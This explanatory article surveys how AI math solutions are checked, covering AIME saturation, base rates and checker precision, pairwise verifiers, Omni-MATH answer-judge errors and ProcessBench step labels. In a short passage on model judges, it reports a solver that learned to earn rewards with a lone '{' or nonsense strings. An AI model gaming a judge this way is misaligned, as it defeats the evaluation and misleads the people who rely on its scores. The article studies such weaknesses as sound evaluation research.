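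A new contest can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the internet with an AI research tool and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and of one HMMT problem. The first AIME problem, for example, comes down to finding the number bases $b$ for which $b+7$ divides $9b+7$, which someone had already asked on Quora. Most of the eight were easy, and they don't think the overlap affected the overall results. A bigger limitation is that the problems are new only to models released before the contest. Models released in 2026 may well have trained on the 2025 papers.

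### From 12% to 98%

The table shows how quickly models improved on AIME. For comparison, the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% in 2025.

| Model | Papers | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 11.7 | Balunovic and colleagues |
| o1 (medium effort) | 2025 | 81.7 | Balunovic and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 95.0 | Balunovic and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2024 and 2025 | 98.1 | Vals AI, April 2026 |
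| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 97 | *Beyond Benchmarks*, May 2026 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, broke down the 2025 results by difficulty, using ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for contests. On this scale, the first three problems of an AIME paper are rated 2 and the last two are rated 6. Several models scored above 95% at every level up to 5. At level 6, which covers only four problems across the two papers, GPT-5 had the best score, 69%. It solved each of the four at least once in four attempts, so Epoch AI attributes the remaining errors to poor reliability rather than a lack of ability.

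GPT-5's score of 95.0% on 120 attempts means six wrong answers, and its score of 69% on 16 attempts means five. So about five of its six errors came from the same four problems.

Balunovic and colleagues expected that contests with a final answer might be saturated as early as 2026, and they were right. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena team's follow-up paper, GPT-5.5 scores 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. The paper concludes that these contests no longer distinguish between frontier models, though they're still useful for evaluating smaller models and new methods.

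Vals AI has archived its AIME test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. At the last update, on April 16, 2026, the top score was 98.13%. The test used the 2024 and 2025 exams, so problems leaked into training data may have raised scores. Each model attempted each of the 60 problems eight times, for 480 attempts in all, and the leader got 9 wrong. Only two wrong answers separated second place from sixth.

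Developers haven't dropped AIME entirely. In August 2026, SK Telecom evaluated A.X K2 on that year's AIME papers and on Apex, a harder set from the MathArena team. Apex has 12 final-answer problems from 2025 contests that none of the models tested in August 2025 could solve. A companion set, Apex Shortlist, has 48 problems that at least one of those models failed to solve. By May 2026, nine months after those tests, the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the shortlist.

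Correct solutions to a saturated test may still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) describes an experiment that had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions to easy problems, then used the results to predict how well each solver would do on harder ones. Across mathematics, science, coding and cybersecurity, the prediction error was about a fifth of that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones. In mathematics alone, where the problems included AIME 2024 to 2026, the method failed to beat the baseline in three of the five half-year periods tested. Even where it works, the method measures the solver's ability, and a set of correct solutions can't show whether a checker catches errors.

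### What happens when errors are rare

A solver that gets 98% of AIME answers right produces, on average, 0.6 wrong solutions in one pass over a year's 30 problems. To collect 300 wrong solutions, a test builder needs about 500 passes, or 15,000 solutions, of which 14,700 have the right answer.

That is affordable, but the wrong solutions would come from very few problems. If they were distributed like GPT-5's errors in 2025, about 250 of the 300 would be attempts at the same four problems. Many would probably share a mistake, so a checker that missed one would tend to miss the others. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. With $n$ solutions, $m$ per problem, and a correlation $\rho$ between the checker's verdicts on two solutions to the same problem, the effective number of independent solutions is

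$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 300 wrong solutions are divided evenly among four problems, there are $m = 75$ per problem. With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, the 300 solutions give about as much information as 8 independent ones, and with a $\rho$ of 0.1, about as much as 36. These correlations are illustrative, but a missed-error rate measured on such a set would be much less certain than one measured on 300 independent solutions.

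Rare errors also change what a checker's verdict means. Take a checker that catches 80% of wrong solutions and rejects 5% of right ones. If $q$ is the share of solutions that are wrong, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.8\,q}{0.8\,q+0.05\,(1-q)}.$$

The table shows the results for 1,000 solutions.

| Share of solutions that are wrong | Wrong solutions flagged | Right solutions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
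|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The checker's balanced accuracy is 87.5% in every row. But when it checks the work of a solver that is right 98% of the time, it raises about three false alarms for every real error it catches. To make 94% of its flags correct again, the checker would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% while still catching 80% of the errors.

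How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged solution. If a program discards it and requests another, the checker is still useful. In the last row, the checker accepts 935 solutions, of which 4 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. If an expert has to examine every flagged solution, they spend most of that time on correct work.

Some of the "false alarms" may also be real errors, because AIME's labels cover only final answers. Suppose that 5% of the 980 right-answer solutions, or 49, contain a faulty step. A perfect checker would flag those 49 and the 20 solutions with wrong answers. Judged by the answer key, only 20 of the 69 flags would be correct, or 29%, barely above the imperfect checker's 25%. The 5% is hypothetical, but experts found far higher rates in older models' solutions to Olympiad problems. When wrong answers are this rare, even a small share of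 flawed solutions with right answers can make the measurement unreliable, and only step labels would fix that.

Another option is to collect errors from weaker solvers. In a single Inspect Evals run on AIME 2026, GPT-5-nano scored 76.7% and GPT-5.4-nano scored 40.0%. At 40%, one pass gives 18 wrong solutions, so 17 passes would give about 300, from at least 18 problems. But these low scores depend on more than the model. GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.75% on the older papers in Vals AI's test. Leaked problems are unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 49 points, and the two tests probably let the model reason for different lengths of time. A test builder could therefore probably get more errors by limiting how long a good solver reasons, but those errors may be easier to spot than the ones it makes after longer reasoning.

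### Choosing among several attempts

Researchers still use AIME to test checkers that choose among several attempts by a mid-strength solver. Lightman and colleagues used the same best-of-$N$ selection on MATH, but recent methods compare attempts with each other as well as scoring each one separately.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has no stable scale when it rates attempts one at a time. On one programming problem, a model gave 10 out of 10 to 12 of 16 attempts, although only 4 of the 16 were correct. The researchers had a model check its own attempts in pairs and rate both from 1 to 10. A wide gap between the two ratings counts for more than a narrow one, and later rounds pair attempts with similar records. On the 2025 HMMT, with 16 attempts per problem, comparing pairs instead of rating attempts separately raised the score by 10.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and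 6.7 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

In July 2026, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, refined the scoring. Their checker also sees two attempts at once, and it scores each on a scale of 20 levels. An ordinary judge reports only the most probable level, so two attempts often tie. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

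$$R=\sum_{g=1}^{20} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g),$$

where $p(v_g)$ is the probability of level $g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. Suppose the checker gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 20 and a 40% chance of a 19, and gives another attempt 55% and 45%. A judge that reports the most probable level would give both a 20. The averages are 19.60 and 19.55, so the first attempt wins narrowly.

The full method averages $R$ over repeated evaluations, and over criteria if there are several, then converts the difference between two attempts' averages into a probability that one is better. To save compute, it doesn't compare every pair. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbors, placing it first in the prompt once and second once to cancel any preference for the attempt that comes first. It then compares the attempts that did best in this round with all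 the others, and selects the one with the best average result.

Kwok and colleagues tested this mainly on coding, robotics and medical tasks, but they also give results for AIME and HMMT. In the table, $N$ is the number of attempts per problem, and the scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | Checking budget | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | none | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Rating each attempt separately | $N$ | 83.3 | 63.5 |
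| Pairs, by the method of Singh and colleagues | $3N$ | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier* | $2N$ | 90.0 | 73.3 |

Any of these checkers is much better than none, and comparing solutions in pairs worked better than rating them separately on both contests. There is less evidence that the newest method chooses better than the older pairwise one. They tied on HMMT, and the newest method's 4-point lead on AIME is about one problem if the test used one year's 30 problems. The newest method's smaller checking budget is a clearer advantage.

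Kwok and colleagues also give no score for majority voting, an important baseline that is easy to compute on AIME because a program can count matching answers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that voting is enough when answers are easy to match, and they developed their method mostly for tasks where voting isn't possible. Without a majority-voting score, it is unclear how much of the 18.5-point gain on AIME required a checker. Kwok and colleagues also don't name the solver or the year of the AIME papers alongside these scores, which makes the gain hard to compare with others.

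The solver matters because it sets how much a checker can gain. If each attempt at a problem is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a perfect checker succeeds whenever at least one of the $N$ attempts is right. Its gain over a single attempt is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N-p.$$

If each of 16 independent attempts has probability $p$ of being correct, choosing among them can raise accuracy by at most 50 percentage points when $p$ is 0.5, 14 points when $p$ is 0.01, and 2 points when $p$ is 0.98. Singh and colleagues found this pattern on a set of programming problems. GPT-OSS-20B solved 99.3% of the easy ones with a single attempt, which left almost nothing to gain. On the hard ones, choosing among 16 attempts raised its score from 40.2% to 63.9%.

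On AIME, the solver in Kwok and colleagues' experiment left 28.5 points to gain, and their checker recovered 18.5, or 65%. If the checker also recovered 65% of the gap left by a solver that scored 98%, it would add only 1.3 points, which is less than half a problem on a year's papers. It would look almost useless even though it was just as good at choosing answers.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) separates the solver's influence from the checker's by deliberately damaging the checker. A small model with about a billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem in the GSM8K test set. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect checker raised that to 77.2%, the share of problems with at least one right solution among the 32. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts at random lowered the score to 53.1%. Flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%, well below the 45.5%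 from majority voting, and flipping half made the checker no better than choosing at random. So the solver set the maximum score, and fairly modest unreliability in the checker lost much of the possible gain. A real checker's mistakes aren't random, and it may do worse than this if it prefers the most convincing wrong solutions.

The gain also depends on how the solver and checker are related. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of many solver–checker pairs, found the smallest gains when a model checked its own work, slightly larger ones when the checker came from the same model family, and the greatest potential gains when the checker came from a different family. Strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek and Qwen3 gained almost nothing from checking themselves. The suggested explanation is that they already check their work while solving. If so, the remaining errors have already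 got past the model's own checks, and the same model is unlikely to catch many of them by reading the solution again.

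## Omni-MATH: when the answer checker is the weak point

AIME answers are easy to mark because they are all whole numbers. Many harder contest problems have answers that are formulas, sets or conditions, and programs make mistakes when comparing these with an answer key. *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,428 problems of this broader kind, and later audits have shown how much these marking mistakes can distort a score.

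### Where the problems and ratings came from

The set is more mixed than its "Olympiad-level" description suggests. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament supplied 2,281 of the problems, just over half. Another 682 come from three introductory school contests (Pascal, Cayley and Fermat), and 308 from the IMO and its lists of candidate problems.

Most of the answers come from official solutions, but 888 come from the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) forum, where any user can post. Gao and colleagues kept a forum problem only if they could extract at least three final answers and all of them matched. Two annotators then checked each problem, and the team dropped those on which the annotators disagreed. In a final sample of 150 problems, 146 answers were correct. At that rate, about 24 of the 888 forum problems would have a wrong answer in the key.

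Each problem has a difficulty rating out of 10. Gao and colleagues copied the AoPS ratings where they existed. For the other contests, they used GPT-4o to rate each problem, giving it the problem, its solution, its source and a set of rated examples. Because the prompt included the source, these ratings may partly reflect a contest's reputation.

Judging by models' accuracy, the difficulty ratings separate easy problems from medium ones well but are a weaker guide to which hard problems are the hardest. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 87% of the problems at level 1, 56% at level 3 and 27% at level 5. Above that its accuracy hardly changed, with 28% at level 7 and 23% at level 9. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini, the strongest model in the paper, fell from 58% at level 5 to 45% at level 9.

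### Equal answers that look different

In a random sample of 200 Omni-MATH answers, 95 were numbers, 51 were single formulas, and 34 were free text. Most of the rest were functions or groups of formulas.

In one problem, the task is to find all positive integers $m$ for which there is a prime $p$ that never divides $n^m-m$, whatever the integer $n$. The reference answer is $m\neq 1$, and one solver answered "all $m\ge 2$". These are equivalent only because the problem restricts $m to positive integers, and a program that compares only the formulas doesn't take that restriction into account. Units cause similar trouble. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based matcher that rejected $45^\circ$ because the reference answer was $\pi/4$.

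Answers that look almost the same can also be different. *ASyMOB* (2025) describes a problem in OlympiadBench whose correct answer is $y=\frac12\sqrt{x}$. The answer key adds a stray comma, "$\frac12,\sqrt{x}$", so a matcher that follows the key rejects the right answer. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite error, in a matcher that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. It would accept 10,001 for 10,000, presumably because it allowed for rounding.

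Some answers describe a family of solutions, such as all positive integers whose prime factors leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), which compares reasoning methods on Omni-MATH, drops these problems because keeping them would mostly test the program that reads the answers.

Gao and colleagues measured the size of the problem by marking o1-mini's answers twice, once with a program based on the algebra package SymPy and once with GPT-4o.

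| | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program: correct | 2,053 | 66 |
| Program: wrong | 545 | 1,764 |

If GPT-4o's marking was always right, the program rejected 21% of the correct answers and accepted 3.6% of the wrong ones. At least 30 of the 66 wrong acceptances happened because the program failed to read either answer and treated the two empty results as equal. o1-mini solved 48% of the problems by the program's marking and 59% by GPT-4o's.

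Gao and colleagues also released a subset of 2,821 problems that rules can mark reliably. They removed problems with complicated answer formats and those where the two methods disagreed about o1-mini's answer. The subset leaves out more than a third of the full set, and a new solver could still write its answers in ways that o1-mini didn't.

### GPT-4o and its small imitator

For the full set, Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the answer judge. It works as follows:

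1. GPT-4o receives the problem, the reference answer and the solver's whole solution. The prompt tells it that the reference answer is always correct.
2. It copies out the solver's final answer and ignores the steps that led there.
3. It writes TRUE if the two answers have the same meaning and FALSE otherwise. An almost correct answer counts as FALSE.
4. It writes a short justification.

The verdict comes before the justification, so GPT-4o can't use the written explanation to work out whether two complicated formulas are equal.

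To test the judge, four graduate students labelled 100 solutions by three models, with two students on each solution. GPT-4o agreed with their final labels on 98. The students mostly relied on the reference answer instead of solving the problem themselves, so the agreement shows that GPT-4o compares answers well but is little evidence that the answer key is right.

GPT-4o costs money to run, so Gao and colleagues also trained a free substitute, Omni-Judge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's judgements, including the justifications. Omni-Judge gave the same verdict as GPT-4o 91% of the time on problems outside its training data, but it agreed with people on only 86 of the 100 solutions with human labels.

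The 91% measures how often Omni-Judge agrees with GPT-4o, including when GPT-4o is wrong. The 86% agreement with people is a rough estimate because it rests on only 100 human labels, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. On those 100 solutions, Omni-Judge matched people 86 times and GPT-4o differed from people only twice, so Omni-Judge can have matched GPT-4o at most 88 times, a little below the 91%.

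Omni-Judge's best result, 95.8% agreement with GPT-4o, was on answers by Mathstral-7B. That model got only 19% of Omni-MATH right, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with GPT-4o about 81% of the time.

Both judges can see the reference answer. Gao and colleagues also tested a checker that could not, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that chose one of several solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-72B. The solver got 36.2% of the problems right with one attempt, 36.3% when the checker chose among 8 and 36.0% when it chose among 256. On a sample of 500 problems, one attempt was right 40.8% of the time and at least one of 8 was right on 57.6%, so the checker was failing to pick out correct solutions that were available.

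### What an audit found in the problems

*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) introduces Omni-MATH-2, a cleaned version of Omni-MATH. A mathematician with PhD-level training read every problem twice to check whether a solver could answer it from the text alone and whether a judge could mark it by comparing final answers. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), some only to fix typesetting and others to restore missing information, and tagged another 247 as unsuitable for ordinary marking. The remaining 4,181 form the filtered set used in later work such as *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of models that review each other's solutions.

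Some of the 247 have more than one tag:

- **Proofs (115).** The reference answer is a phrase such as "Proven", so a judge has nothing to compare. Gao and colleagues had told their annotators to remove proof problems, but many got through.
- **Images (61).** One problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that isn't there. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked it wrong.
- **Estimates (54).** The contest gives partial credit for being close, but the judges want the exact value. GPT-5 estimated 143,498 for a count whose true value is 130,348. The contest's formula gives that 18.4 points out of 25, and Omni-Judge gave it nothing.
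- **Unusable problems (25).** These include duplicates, empty entries and questions that no solver could answer. One asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a 2023 tournament. GPT-5 correctly answered 22, which may be a lucky guess or a sign that it had seen the problem.

GPT-5 flagged 28 of the 61 image problems as lacking necessary information, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that they did. Omni-Judge marked 27 of those 28 replies wrong. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5 that the team used as a second judge, marked all 28 wrong. A better judge doesn't help here because the prompt gives the judge no way to reject the problem.

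### Two judges, two rankings

Ballon and colleagues then had five leading models of late 2025 solve the 4,181 filtered problems. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, whose response format puts its reasoning before its verdict, marked the same answers. The table gives each solver's score in percent. The last column is the score Omni-Judge gave minus the score GPT-5 mini gave on the hardest quarter of the problems.

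| Solver | GPT-5 mini | Omni-Judge | Difference on the hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9 | 83.4 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9 | 87.0 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 83.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0 | 77.5 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 74.9 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with one judge and third with the other. Omni-Judge's mistakes affect some solvers more than others, so they partly determine which model it ranks first.

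The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these to determine which judge was wrong. Excluding cases where the problem or its answer key was flawed, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4%, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equal. In one case it rejected $\frac{3+\sqrt{93}}{6}$ because the reference answer was written as $\frac12+\frac{\sqrt{93}}{6}$.

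Other answers took some mathematics to check. For one problem, the reference answer is the sum $\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\,2i-1)$, and GPT-5 gave $\lceil n(n+1)/3\rceil$. For $n=4$, the sum is $1+3+2+1=7$, and $20/3$ rounds up to 7. The two are equal for every $n$, but proving it takes a short argument. GPT-5 mini accepted the answer and Omni-Judge rejected it.

The 96.4% applies only to disagreements between the judges. If it holds for all 338 disagreements, Omni-Judge misjudged about 8% of GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong, which no one examined. The experts also reviewed only GPT-5's answers, although the two judges' scores differed far more for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini might be more likely to accept GPT-5's mistakes because the two models are from the same family, though the experts found little sign of that.

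### How judge errors pass for solver errors

GPT-5's two scores differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers, even though the two judges disagreed on 338. Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so the disagreements nearly cancel in the total. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are right, Omni-Judge rejected only about 5% of the correct answers but accepted about 23% of the wrong ones.

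Omni-Judge marked about 690 of GPT-5's answers wrong in all, so more than a quarter of GPT-5's apparent errors were correct answers. At the same two rates, more than three quarters of the apparent errors would be correct answers for a solver that was right 98% of the time. Even a perfect solver would score only about 95%, and leaderboard readers would probably assume that the last 5% of the problems were very hard.

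A researcher who used Omni-Judge to collect GPT-5's wrong solutions for a test of error detection would get many correct solutions too. ProcessBench, which takes some of its problems from Omni-MATH, uses human experts to label the steps.

A more capable judge removes most of this noise but still depends on the answer key. Ballon and colleagues found faulty data behind 14 of the 100 disagreements, including 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ such that $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs, all containing a 1. But $(9,2)$ also works, since $85/17=5$, as do infinitely many other pairs. GPT-5 described the full family. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the key and rejected this answer. Omni-Judge, the weaker judge, was right to accept it but did so for a bad reason, that the four listed pairs belong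 to the family.

If 14% of all 338 disagreements have such a cause, about 47 problems, or 1.1% of the cleaned set, are faulty. The true number is probably higher, because Ballon and colleagues did not check the answer key systematically.

### Rules against models in 2025 and 2026

Rule-based matchers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested several matchers on solutions to problems from four mathematics training sets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. Two people checked a sample of the labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o. *General-Reasoner* (2025) made a similar comparison across all subjects, using 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct.

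| Answers | Matcher | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | Simple string matching | 14 |
| Mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | Rules that interpret formulas | 7 |
| Mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | Small model trained to compare answers | 3 |
| Mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | Rules, then the trained model | 1 |
| All subjects (*General-Reasoner*) | Rules | 78 |
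| All subjects (*General-Reasoner*) | Trained model | 21 |

In the mathematics tests, at least 98% of the answers that each of these matchers accepted were correct. The trained models rejected fewer correct answers than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model without that training, which rejected about as many as the better rules did. Huang and colleagues also found that rules reject more correct answers from stronger solvers, which solve problems with more complicated answers. Omni-Judge's marking similarly gets worse on harder problems.

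The settings of a matcher can matter as much as its type. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites reference answers in ways that provably preserve their meaning, so any rejection is a mistake and no person has to judge it. Four set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two of them used the same library with different settings, yet their acceptance rates differed by 26 points. They disagreed on 49.9% of the answers, so each must have accepted some forms that the other rejected. Real solvers don't write answers in these proportions, so the figures don't measure how often a matcher fails in practice. But Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based matcher, of which 38.5% were correct.

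Simple answer formats avoid most of these checking problems. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses Korean university entrance questions, compared GPT-5 as a judge with exact matching on whole-number answers. The two methods agreed on 99.31% of the 70,431 runs where the matching rules could find an answer. The rules found no answer in another quarter of the runs.

Model judges have a different weakness, in that some inputs trick them into accepting. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that replaced answers with a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. This hardly affects a leaderboard, because ordinary solvers rarely submit a lone bracket, but it matters a great deal when a solver trains against the judge. In one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, the solver learned to earn rewards with a single "{"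 or a long string of nonsense.

A common compromise is to run the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a model. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) does this with SymPy and a model judge. The model can accept correct answers that the rules rejected, but it can't catch wrong answers that the rules accepted, and it may accept more wrong ones. It also has to judge the difficult cases. When Huang and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model only the answers that the rules had not accepted, 21% of those it accepted were wrong.

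Ballon and colleagues recommend using several judges on contested answers. This would help less if the judges make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

Judge instructions are still not standardized. The SageMath study tells its judge to accept any equivalent form, whereas the prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* allows only trivial formatting differences. A judge that followed the second prompt literally would reject $45^\circ$ when the reference answer is $\pi/4$. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) has each solver judge its own final answers against the key, and acknowledges that a stronger judge could change the scores.

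## ProcessBench: how experts labelled 3,400 solutions

A judge that only compares final answers, like those used on Omni-MATH, can't detect a mistake that leaves the answer right. Finding such mistakes requires reading the working. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team had mathematicians read 3,400 model-written solutions and mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one.

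### Problems, solvers and steps

The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. GSM8K supplies 400 of the solutions and the other three supply 1,000 each.

Twelve open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Four came from Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 series and eight from Alibaba's Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math series. On the two Olympiad-level sets, Zheng and colleagues left out four models that solved too few problems, and a bug in their code excluded two others from the MATH portion. Qwen models wrote about 69% of all the solutions. This matters when the checker is also a Qwen model, because *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that checking helps less when the checker and the solver come from the same model family.

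Models usually separate their steps with blank lines, but some put one after every short sentence and others write several deductions in one long paragraph. To make the steps more consistent, Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones at logical points. The model changed the wording of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers dropped any whose final answer had changed. Other wording changes could remain, but the experts labelled the re-divided text, so their labels should still fit it. The re-divided flawed solutions have 5.3 steps on average for GSM8K, 6.8 for MATH and nearly 9 for the Olympiad-level sets.

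Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also compared each final answer with the reference answer. Zheng and colleagues then drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, 200 of each from GSM8K and 500 of each from every other source. They chose solutions from across the solvers so that neither the strongest nor the weakest supplied too many.

### Three matching labels out of five

The annotators all had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam and a tutorial on the task, but they still struggled with the harder problems. Although they didn't have to solve anything themselves, they told the researchers that they hesitated over a step when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, which made the labelling slower and less accurate.

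Zheng and colleagues therefore gave the experts reference solutions, but told them to check every step of the model's solution anyway. Lightman and colleagues had withheld reference solutions from the PRM800K labellers to avoid biasing them towards one method. An expert with a reference is more likely to notice that a solution has gone wrong, but may also be too suspicious of an unusual approach that works. The critic models that Zheng and colleagues tested received only the problem and the solution, so their task was harder than the experts'.

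The labelling worked as follows:

1. Three experts separately named the earliest wrong step or reported that there was none.
2. If all three gave the same label, that label was final.
3. If not, a fourth expert and then, if necessary, a fifth labelled the solution, until three labels matched.
4. If five experts produced no three matching labels, for example because they split 2–2–1, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution.

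ProcessBench also excludes solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the experts found no mistake. These made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the Olympiad-level sets. Given what later audits found in Omni-MATH, some were probably correct solutions to problems with a faulty answer key. The rule can't catch cases where a faulty reference solution leads the experts to mark a sound step as wrong.

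About 30% of the solutions were discarded during labelling, so the experts must have read roughly 4,900 to produce the final 3,400.

### The cosine of 568 degrees

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the task with a MATH problem: find the integer $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ=\cos 568^\circ$. Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved it in five steps, which ProcessBench numbers from 0:

- **Step 0.** The cosine repeats every $360^\circ$.
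- **Step 1.** Since $568^\circ-360^\circ=208^\circ$, $\cos 568^\circ=\cos 208^\circ$.
- **Step 2.** The cosine is symmetric about $180^\circ$, so $\cos\theta=\cos(180^\circ-\theta)$, and therefore $\cos 208^\circ=\cos(-28^\circ)$.
- **Step 3.** The cosine is an even function, so $\cos(-28^\circ)=\cos 28^\circ$.
- **Step 4.** The answer is $n=28$.

Steps 0 and 1 are correct. The formula in step 2 has the wrong sign, since $\cos(180^\circ-\theta)=-\cos\theta$. For example, $\cos 208^\circ$ is about $-0.883$ and $\cos(-28^\circ)$ is about $+0.883$, so the label is 2.

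The mistake is easy to read past because the words before the formula are true. The graph of the cosine *is* symmetric about $180^\circ$, but that symmetry means $\cos\theta=\cos(360^\circ-\theta)$. Applied to $208^\circ$, it gives

$$\cos 208^\circ=\cos(360^\circ-208^\circ)=\cos 152^\circ,$$

so $n=152$. No other value works, because the cosine decreases all the way from $0^\circ$ to $180^\circ$.

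A checker has to find the false formula here, so knowing that the answer is 152 isn't enough. QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the critic models in the study, found it by trying $\theta=30^\circ$. The formula would make $\cos 30^\circ$ equal to $\cos 150^\circ$, but these have opposite signs.

### What the experts counted as an error

The instructions describe four kinds of error:

- **Mathematical:** a wrong calculation, algebraic manipulation or use of a formula.
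- **Logical:** an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption.
- **Conceptual:** a misunderstanding of the problem or of a mathematical idea.
- **Completeness:** a missing condition, constraint or justification that affects whether the solution is valid.

Zheng and colleagues offered the list as a guide and encouraged the experts to use their own judgement. They didn't ask the experts to classify each error, because the types are hard to separate. The error in step 2 above, for example, could be a misused formula or a misunderstanding of symmetry.

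The same solution shows why the experts label only the first error. Step 3 is a true statement about the cosine, but it continues a calculation that has already gone wrong. The experts stop labelling before that step, so they don't have to decide whether to call it correct. However, a checker that misses the first error gets no credit for finding a second, unrelated one.

The wrong solutions in ProcessBench continue to the end after the first error, unlike those in PRM800K's second phase, so a solution's length doesn't reveal where its first error is. The position is still partly predictable, because many first errors are in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 for the Olympiad-level sets.

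### Right answers with wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues balanced the solutions between right and wrong final answers. In the harder sets, however, many solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, so the experts labelled far more solutions as flawed than as correct.

| Source | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5 |
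| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8 |

The rate of wrong steps rose with difficulty for every solver, and no solver was much worse than the others. Weaker solvers can't explain the increase, since the four excluded from the Olympiad-level sets were among the weaker ones. The same team found the same pattern when people hand-checked new solutions from a single solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025).

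Some of the flawed solutions might have had wrong answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted by mistake, but the effect is probably modest. If a solver got 30% of the Omni-MATH problems right and the model accepted 5% of the solver's wrong answers, about 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The share of flawed solutions among those with right answers would then be about 46% instead of 51.8%.

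ProcessBench's solvers are old, but there is good evidence that newer, stronger models also reach right answers through invalid reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to problems that included Olympiad-level mathematics. It flagged about 31% of the mathematics solutions for using an invalid shortcut, and correcting the estimate with experts' labels raised it to about 37%. These figures aren't directly comparable with ProcessBench's 51.8%, because the problems are different and an invalid shortcut is a narrower fault than a wrong step.

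### What this means for training on final answers

If training rewarded solvers like these for correct final answers on problems like those in Omni-MATH, more than half of the rewarded solutions would contain a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues call this an underlying limitation of rewarding only final answers.

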